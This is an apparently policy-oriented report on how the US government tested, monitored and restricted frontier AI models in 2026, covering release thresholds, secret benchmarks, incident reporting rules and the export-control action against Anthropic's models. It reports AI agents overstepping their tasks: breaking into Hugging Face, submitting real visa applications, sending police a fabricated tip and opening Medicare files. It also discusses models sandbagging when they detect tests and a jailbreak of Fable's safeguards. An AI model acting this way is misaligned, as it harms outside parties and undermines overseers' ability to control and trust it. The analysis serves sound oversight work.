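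Officials may need to delay a model's release even when the model is probably safe. Suppose that a delay costs $1.7 billion and would avert a $50 billion loss if the model is dangerous. Delay is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 3.4%, because that chance multiplied by $50 billion is then more than $1.7 billion. If a model is 70% likely to be safe after an alarm, the expected loss from release is 30% of $50 billion, or about $15 billion, so the official should delay.

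After a clean result, the chance of danger is 10 in 865, or about 1.2%. The expected loss is about $0.6 billion, less than the cost of a delay, so the official should let the release go ahead. Without the test, the official would have only the original 5% estimate, which is above the 3.4% threshold, and would have to delay every model. The test is worth having in this example largely because it lets 865 out of 1,000 models go ahead.

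These answers depend on the assumptions. If a delay would avert the loss only half the time, the break-even point doubles to 6.8%. If the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, the chance of danger after a clean result rises to about 3.4%, and a clean result is no longer a good reason to release the model. For frontier models, both the starting probability and the catch rate are largely matters of judgement. If an agency states its numbers, others can at least see which ones they disagree with.

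### Executive Order 14409

The classified threshold for covered frontier models comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold. The NSA Director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

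The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can offer the government up to 30 days' access and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will receive the model next.

The partners get early access mainly to defend themselves. An electricity company or a bank can use the model to find weaknesses in its own software and repair them before attackers get the same help. A separate part of the order creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check reports of software weaknesses and coordinate repairs.

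The order excludes compulsory licensing, preclearance and permits, and developers face no penalty for declining to take part. Once a model is designated, its developer is invited to share it, but the order doesn't say what officials should do if the tests go badly.

Developers cannot opt out of the "covered frontier model" designation itself. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, as saying that it "isn't voluntary at all". The NSA uses a benchmark that developers can neither see nor contest to decide which models are covered, and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

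Developers may also find it hard to decline the rest. Conner points out in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to remove two Anthropic models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This is good evidence of pressure on developers, though the export controls relied on powers separate from the order.

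The order leaves gaps even if every developer cooperates. It covers only cyber capability, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. It does not say whether a developer should resubmit a model after further training, although AISI's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that a later version can be much stronger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that 30 days may be too short to find some risks and that the order provides no new money. Bills in Congress would make some testing compulsory.

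On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework and that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

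The public learns about particular reviews mainly when a company mentions them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the government had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process productive (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Astra*). The NSA wants access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

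### Who checks the benchmark

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake in the benchmark. The order gives the Treasury and CISA a part in designing the benchmark, which is some protection, but both belong to the executive branch, as the NSA does, and neither is responsible for checking the NSA's work.

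The proposed remedy is for the Defense Department to appoint independent assessors from its federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run for the government. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is one such centre, and MITRE runs another. The assessors would act as intermediaries between the developers and the deciding agencies, and officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services for federal use in a similar way.

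These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Adding another assessor would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, but the Federation considers this manageable.

The centres are less independent of the government because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for them. They would probably be good at finding a technical fault in the benchmark but less able to resist an administration that wanted a particular answer. A second technical opinion would still be clearly better than none.

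The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does. By early August roughly 100 organisations had early access, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no rules for choosing them. Early access is useful for defence and commercially valuable, so companies without it have reason to ask why others have it.

### How much to keep secret

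There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that if foreign governments could study the benchmark, they could work out which methods of attack the United States can and cannot detect. Developers could also train models on published questions, and a developer that knew the exact pass mark could aim just below it.

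But secrecy makes errors and favouritism harder to find. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Small developers and outside researchers can't tell where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. They have also lost access to new CAISI assessments, which the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

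De Mooy suggests a compromise based on export controls. For decades the government has published the technical limits that bring encryption or computer hardware under export control, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the kinds of cyber capability that lead to a review and the standard of evidence it applies, without releasing any test questions. AISI's reports are some evidence that this is feasible, since they outline the simulated attack and give the success rates.

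De Mooy would also limit the possible outcomes of a review to permission to proceed, conditions, a limited release, a short delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. Officials would explain each decision in writing. If they reached no decision in time, the developer could release the model.

The fixed list would help officials turn a result into an action, and developers would know what to expect. The automatic release is harder to defend. It would stop the government from delaying a model indefinitely, but testers are most likely to run out of time on a model that is unusually capable or difficult to assess.

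### The limits of testing in 2026

Some of the tests are now too easy for the strongest models. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's shorter cyber tasks. The longest of these tasks takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more.

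Mythos Preview passed all six tests on every attempt, even with the low limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, passed five of them every time, and passed the sixth every time once the AI Security Institute (AISI) removed the limit. A test that a model always passes shows only the minimum level of the model's ability. Without the token limit, AISI could not calculate time horizons for the strongest models.

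Harder tests take time to build, and measuring how long people take to complete them is expensive. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its shorter tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The six longest tasks have only a few human timings, so the measurements are least reliable at the task lengths the best models now reach.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The absence of defenders in a simulated company could reveal the test, and a model that noticed might perform below its ability or behave better than it would in ordinary use. This casts more doubt on failed attacks than on successful ones, because a model can hide an ability but can't complete an attack that is beyond it. In the hypothetical example above, hiding abilities would lower the share of dangerous models that the test catches, so a clean result would be weaker evidence that a model is not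 dangerous.

Testers can make the simulation more realistic and read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. With enough access, they can retrain a copy to see whether hidden abilities appear. None of these methods can prove that a model isn't holding back.

Tests of a single model can miss dangers that arise when several work together. De Mooy gives the example of agents that share memory, use one another's tools and pass on permissions. A model that looks manageable alone may be able to do much more in such a system, so testers would have to examine the whole system, including the data and tools it can access.

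Results also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. Even at the February rate, the horizon would more than double in six months. AISI cautions that its estimates rest on a small number of models and that the latest results may not mark a new trend.

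By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released several newer models, so the spring results no longer described the strongest systems. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold later models from AISI until US officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

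## Finding out when something has gone wrong

Besides testing what a model might do, officials need to know when one has already done something it shouldn't have, whether in public use or inside a company's own test environment. They may hear this from the developer, a victim, the government's cyber defenders, its intelligence agencies or an employee who comes forward. Each of these sources misses something, and in several cases in 2026 officials didn't find out for months.

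### Where the information comes from

Developers usually know the most, because they hold the records of what their agents did. In summer 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. No outsider could have done that search. But a developer has to look for incidents and then decide to report them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. The executive thinks the real number is probably over 80, but that is his own tally and his company sells security services, so it is only a rough guide.

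Victims sometimes notice an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July, but many notice nothing. Two of the organizations that Anthropic reached about its three cases had not noticed the activity until Anthropic told them. Even victims that notice an incident may not realise that an AI agent was responsible.

Government cyber defenders watch public networks and take reports from companies. They mainly look for intrusions, so they can miss an AI agent that misuses a public web form without breaking into anything. Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may not capture unauthorised actions by agents (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*).

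Intelligence agencies may be the only source of information about an incident in a country that won't report it. They are less useful at home, where the law restricts spying on companies. An intercepted conversation may reveal that something went wrong without revealing what the system did. Secrecy can also stop an agency from warning the people at risk.

Employees can reveal incidents that their managers have decided not to report. But an employee may know only about their own team's work, and they can lose their job for speaking up. California's frontier AI law protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in the Congress elected in November 2026 might support protecting AI whistleblowers and requiring incident reports to Congress, though he is less sure of this than of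 support for export controls.

Someone also has to compare the reports from different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents that began in an outside company's test environment. Irregular, an evaluation company, later explained that its customers' disclosures all came from the same fault in one test scenario. An official who read the disclosures separately could easily have counted one fault as several.

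### What counts as an incident

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, CISA and the NSA, issued voluntary guidance for companies that train or test advanced agents, under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It uses "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's term for AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the guidance the federal government's most detailed on securing the closed environments in which companies test models.

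The guidance defines what counts as a control incident. An agent's significant actions are "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed them. The operator's limits can be explicit or implicit, and can serve to define the task or to keep humans in charge. An incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the attack is not a control incident.

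A near-miss is an event that created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, a tester might find, just before a run begins, that a supposedly isolated machine can reach the internet.

US law defines a cybersecurity incident differently, as an event that without lawful authority jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that violates the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. The agencies explain that a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident, although one event can be both.

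| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave a test and break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| An Anthropic model files practice visa applications on the real website | Probably | Arguable: it compromised no system but may have broken the site's rules |
| A criminal tricks an agent into stealing files | No | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment that its operator had ruled out | Yes, if significant | Not necessarily |

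The agencies' definition covers problems at an earlier stage than one based on harm. The World Internet Conference, for example, defines an AI incident by consequences such as injury, property loss or disruption to critical infrastructure, so a failure to process visa applications might not count.

The word "significant" is the weak point, because the agencies recommend that each company set its own criteria and severity scores. They leave a common scoring system to future work, and until one exists, two companies can reasonably disagree about whether the same event is worth reporting.

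The Mitiga executive objects to the exclusion of attacks that work through an agent, since someone whose data an agent has stolen needs the same help whether or not an attacker directed it. But it makes sense to separate these attacks from cases where an agent exceeds its task unprompted when investigating causes, because better defences against hidden instructions won't prevent the unprompted cases. NIST plans to cover the excluded incidents elsewhere. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering one part of its main incident guidance for attacks on AI systems and another for misuse, malfunction and other harmful actions.

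### Preserving evidence and restarting

Investigators may not be able to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can behave differently when it faces the same situation again. The company therefore has to preserve the evidence from the original event. National Law Review lists what the agencies want companies to keep, as far as an investigation needs it:

- the model's weights and the intermediate versions saved during training;
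- the environment in which the agent was working;
- network records and tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs of the agent's actions and written reasoning;
- actions and requests to use tools that the system rejected.

The rejected requests can show what the agent was trying to do before it succeeded. People should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps with the investigation should come from a different model family, presumably because a related model might share the fault or overlook it. The company should also check whether similar agents did the same thing.

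Before the company resumes the work, the agencies recommend that it:

1. rebuild the system from versions it has verified, and repair or report the weaknesses the agent exploited;
2. confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work;
3. check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it;
4. record the decision to restart and the risk that remains, and write a report on what happened.

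An incident during training needs extra care because if the company simply trains the model not to repeat the behaviour that monitors detected, the model may learn to do it less visibly. The agencies recommend recovery methods that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

The guidance leaves the decision to restart with the company's senior leaders, who may be under pressure to finish a training run. Officials can check the decision only if the company shares its records.

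Companies should also warn everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it passed through to reach another target. Once companies have made any reports the law requires, the agencies invite them to send information about control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI, the renamed US testing centre, and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. CAISSI has little spare capacity to analyse this information because it has a small budget and no permanent leader.

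### The White House reporting process

The White House had meanwhile begun work on a broader process that would also cover hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). On 9 October its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that AI companies had to disclose incidents and repair the harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The statement included no penalty or means of enforcement.

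At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to design a way for developers to report incidents to federal officials. It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Two days later Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said it was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk (2026)). That is hard to reconcile with the announcement of 9 October. Most likely, the White House made a forceful demand before settling on a legal rule. The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the President, so they should be due in the first half of February 2027.

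On 4 November Michael said the task force would publish all the laws that apply to American AI developers "in the next week or two", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. By mid-November the task force was also urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This is a news item on a software vendor's website, so the exact terms are uncertain. Such a request might influence federal regulators, but it would not bind courts, state authorities or private plaintiffs.

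The companies are also hiring outside auditors, who could give officials another source of information. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that developers promised to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027. Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of the task force, has suggested that auditors report to company boards and that officials remain able to check compliance (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). The government would then hear of an incident only after the company's board did, unless officials asked first.

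### Three delays

A late report can result from three delays: the time from the event to its detection, from detection to telling the government, and from detection to telling the victim. Better monitoring shortens the first delay, and reporting rules shorten the other two.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files on the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. Because the agency is part of the government, this message notified both the victim and the government.

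The 84 days could mean that OpenAI noticed on the first day and kept the news from Australia for nearly three months, or that it noticed on 9 September and reported promptly, but only after its monitoring had failed for 83 days. Regulators need the date of detection to tell which happened, so a reporting form should ask for it and for the evidence behind it.

An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic did not detect it for 72 days, until about 28 September, and told the police in early October, three to eleven days later. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident. Almost all of that delay came before detection. Anthropic published an account of several incidents on 9 October, so federal officials could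 also have known within about eleven days of detection.

Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It submitted one incomplete application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic told the department about them on 8 October.

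That was at least 130 days after the May application and 38 to 68 days after those in August. As with Medicare, dividing the total requires the date of detection. The May application was also a missed warning. If Anthropic had spotted it and fixed the test, it could have prevented the other 19.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to telling the government | Detection to telling the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
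| Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear; 84 days in total from the event | Same message |
| Philadelphia police | 72 days | At most about 11 days | About 3–11 days |
| Visa applications | Unclear | Unclear; 38–68 days in total for August, at least 130 for May | Same message |

Evidence can also be lost before a victim is warned. If a victim deletes its access logs after 60 days and is warned on day 84, it can no longer use them to check the developer's account of what happened. The Mitiga executive therefore recommends that organizations keep these logs longer.

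Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected and stopped an attack on its systems before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI reached its conclusion on 20 July and made it public the next day. An official relying on these announcements would have known about the break-in for five days before learning that it was also a control incident at an AI developer.

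By then Hugging Face had contained the attack. Officials could investigate, warn other possible victims and ask OpenAI about its remaining agents, but no dedicated federal scheme required OpenAI to report. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) describes two bills that members of Congress introduced on 23 July. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give officials emergency powers to intervene. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach.

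### Reporting deadlines

California, New York and the European Union have set reporting rules for developers of frontier models. The periods below start when the developer discovers the incident or, under the EU code of practice, learns that its model was involved.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
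| New York's RAISE Act | State authorities | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2–15 days, depending on the harm | Duty in force since August 2025 |

Developers that sign the voluntary EU code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

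These laws probably did not require reports of all three cases. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers catastrophic harm, certain events that cause death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Neither the false tip nor the visa applications clearly fit this definition. In the EU, a "serious incident" must involve serious harm to people, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

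The deadlines are still useful for comparison. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police within California's 15-day deadline but may have missed New York's 72-hour one. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have met a 15-day deadline only if it discovered the breach on or after 26 August, and a 72-hour deadline only if it did so on or after 7 September. For the visa applications, the dates are 23 September and 5 October.

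A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the police tip. It could even discourage a company from looking closely, since it doesn't start until the company finds something. A government could instead require regular reviews of agents' records and set a deadline for reporting anything found in them.

The deadlines also cover only reports to public authorities. A developer could meet all of them without warning a private company that its network had been compromised, unless another law, such as one on data breaches, required it. A separate deadline for warning victims would close that gap.

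A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

### Candour and liability

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers already knew and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to prove much the same things. Records of near-misses can be especially damaging, because they may show that the company had a warning and carried on.

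Companies can respond by putting lawyers in charge of the investigation, which in some circumstances lets them use legal privilege to withhold documents from opponents in court. The October guidance does not mention privilege, and the National Law Review article advises companies to plan for it. This is sensible advice for a company, but it gives engineers a reason to write less down and may delay information reaching the government.

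A Justice Department memorandum of 13 October created a task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and develop guidance on prosecutions, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Two days later, the White House asked Michael to design a process that depends on companies being open.

Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide weaknesses because they feared automatic punishment or shutdowns. His argument about incentives is plausible, but it is not evidence of how AI developers behave. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed embarrassing incidents in 2026 without any general protection from liability, though nobody outside the companies knows how many they did not disclose.

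American aviation has had a compromise since 1976. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database.

The FAA cannot use a report to penalise the person who sent it, except when the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it will normally waive the fine or licence suspension if the person reported within ten days, acted inadvertently and had no violation in the previous five years.

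A reporting system for AI could copy the aviation system's neutral recipient and exclusions, but anonymity would be harder. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a few details in a report could identify the developer. The aviation system also protects individuals rather than airlines, so the closest equivalent would be a confidential channel for engineers at AI companies. It could reveal near-misses that their employers had not reported.

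Hoefer notes that GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends extending reporting rules to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. Legal protection is easiest to offer for near-misses because nobody has suffered a loss that a lawsuit could compensate.

Protecting companies that report failures could shield negligence. A company might run AI agents with careless controls, report each failure promptly and avoid the consequences, while its victims paid for the damage. Broad immunity would encourage this and put competitors that had spent money on better controls at a disadvantage.

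A narrower rule could stop regulators and plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs, emails and witnesses. It could exclude reckless or deliberate conduct and apply only if the company reported on time, preserved the evidence and warned the victims. California already exempts incident reports from its public-records law, which keeps them from competitors and the press but still lets the state act on them.

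Even the narrow rule has a drawback, because a victim may be unable to prove what happened without the developer's logs. When an AI agent has harmed someone outside the company, the victim's claim to the facts should probably outweigh the company's interest in confidentiality.

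## Deciding who in government decides

Good tests and timely incident reports affect what happens to a model only if the person who decides has to consider them. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Government testers had examined one of them days earlier, but their findings seem to have played little part in the decision.

### Choices in designing the system

An agency that tests AI systems can be set up as an adviser, which officials are free to ignore, or as a regulator. A regulator can act on its own findings, but companies may be less open with it.

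A government can also keep the agency as an adviser and require officials to respond to its reports. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't regulate anyone. The Transportation Secretary must still reply in writing to its recommendations within 90 days. Nobody has a similar duty to respond to CAISI.

The agency can be separate or part of a department. Ministers find it harder to silence a separate agency, but a small one may have nobody to speak for it when the cabinet discusses a crisis. An office within a department can work through its minister if the minister is interested.

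Testers can investigate the technical question of whether a model can break into a bank. Deciding whether that risk justifies withdrawing a product from millions of users is a political judgment, and voters should be able to hold someone responsible for it. Problems arise when politicians guess at the technical answer, or when testers call a model "approved" and appear to have made the political decision.

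Officials can judge each case as it arises or commit in advance to act when a model crosses a threshold. Case-by-case judgement lets them respond to dangers nobody foresaw, but similar models may get different treatment. A threshold is more predictable, although it may be set too high or too low.

### The action against Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

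Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. After the administration approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier Mythos model, Anthropic added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

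On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

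Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, reconstruct the following day from anonymous officials' accounts. In the morning, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles discussed the model with other senior officials. Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in three calls and urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, and several White House aides joined some of the calls. Cai and Haslett name no officials from CAISI.

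Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow but did not persuade them. An unnamed US official told Axios that Lutnick was acting at President Trump's direction (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). A person close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for every customer. When Amodei called Lutnick to say that the order would take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the official who spoke to Axios.

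### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the models. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

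Lutnick's letter to Anthropic threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg journalists who saw a copy (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times).

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

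Both grounds are open to challenge. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power. The rule on military intelligence names specific countries, but the letter applied to all foreigners. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". One of Anthropic's customers, which has staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

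The choice of instrument also determined who decided. Lutnick could sign the letter without showing Anthropic any evidence or consulting CAISI, even though CAISI is part of his department. The order was a poor fit for the danger because it kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defence, as Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out to The Irish Times.

### What the testers had found

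People close to the matter told The Irish Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch days before its release. The sources did not name CAISI, but Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model and that its head, Chris Fall, was briefed on what the model could do. Anthropic maintains that the government explicitly approved the release.

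It is unclear what this approval meant. CAISI has no power to clear a model for sale, and Executive Order 14409 had ruled out mandatory preclearance ten days before the letter. The testers may have given a favourable opinion or just raised no objection. Either way, the approval did not bind Lutnick, so Anthropic could not rely on it.

The officials did have some technical advice. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". The decision therefore probably reflected the NSA's view of the danger more than CAISI's. No procedure required anyone to compare the two agencies' evidence if they disagreed.

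Anthropic later tested the technique on other models and found that at least eight, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software weakness. If this is correct, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that particular help from attackers. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but cybersecurity experts also wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same problem. The officials' best counter-argument is that Fable is much more capable than Haiku, so even a small gap in its safeguards deserves attention.

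### What the two sides dispute

Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost everything on the public record was secondhand and many of the sources had a stake in the story. The accounts below come from Anthropic's statements, Cai and Haslett, The Irish Times, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Fortune (2026) and Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026).

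| Question | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It posed a security risk (unnamed officials) | It was narrow and revealed only minor, known weaknesses (company statement) |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes (White House adviser David Sacks, and unnamed officials) | No (unnamed person close to the company) |
| Should Anthropic have released Fable? | No, because it knew a bypass was possible (unnamed official) | Yes, because the government approved and no developer can prevent every bypass (company statements) |
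| Did Chinese access play a part? | Yes, in part (one unnamed person) | Anthropic had already cut off the telecommunications company (unnamed person close to the company) |
| Was the Pentagon dispute a factor? | No (Sacks and unnamed officials), although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the two | The order was a "misunderstanding" (company statement) |

Sacks said the administration had issued the order reluctantly. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process under a statute. The two sides therefore disagreed more about how the government had used this power than about whether it should have it.

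### Why access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. An unnamed US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate, which led to further fixes.

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, use Mythos 5. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

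The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful models, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing for joint research. Bessent and Wiles had also pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, according to Transformer. These accounts don't establish whether the classifier, the promises or the political pressure mattered most.

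CAISI appears to have had more influence over lifting the order than over imposing it. Officials did not have to consult it on 12 June, but once they had made the models' return depend on a repair, they needed someone to check the repair.

Accounts of what CAISI concluded are hard to reconcile. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both "extraordinarily strong". The unnamed official told Axios that the centre found the first changes inadequate. Both could be true if strong safeguards still had a gap that worried the testers. CAISI's own report might settle this, but that same month the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

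### The delay of GPT-5.6

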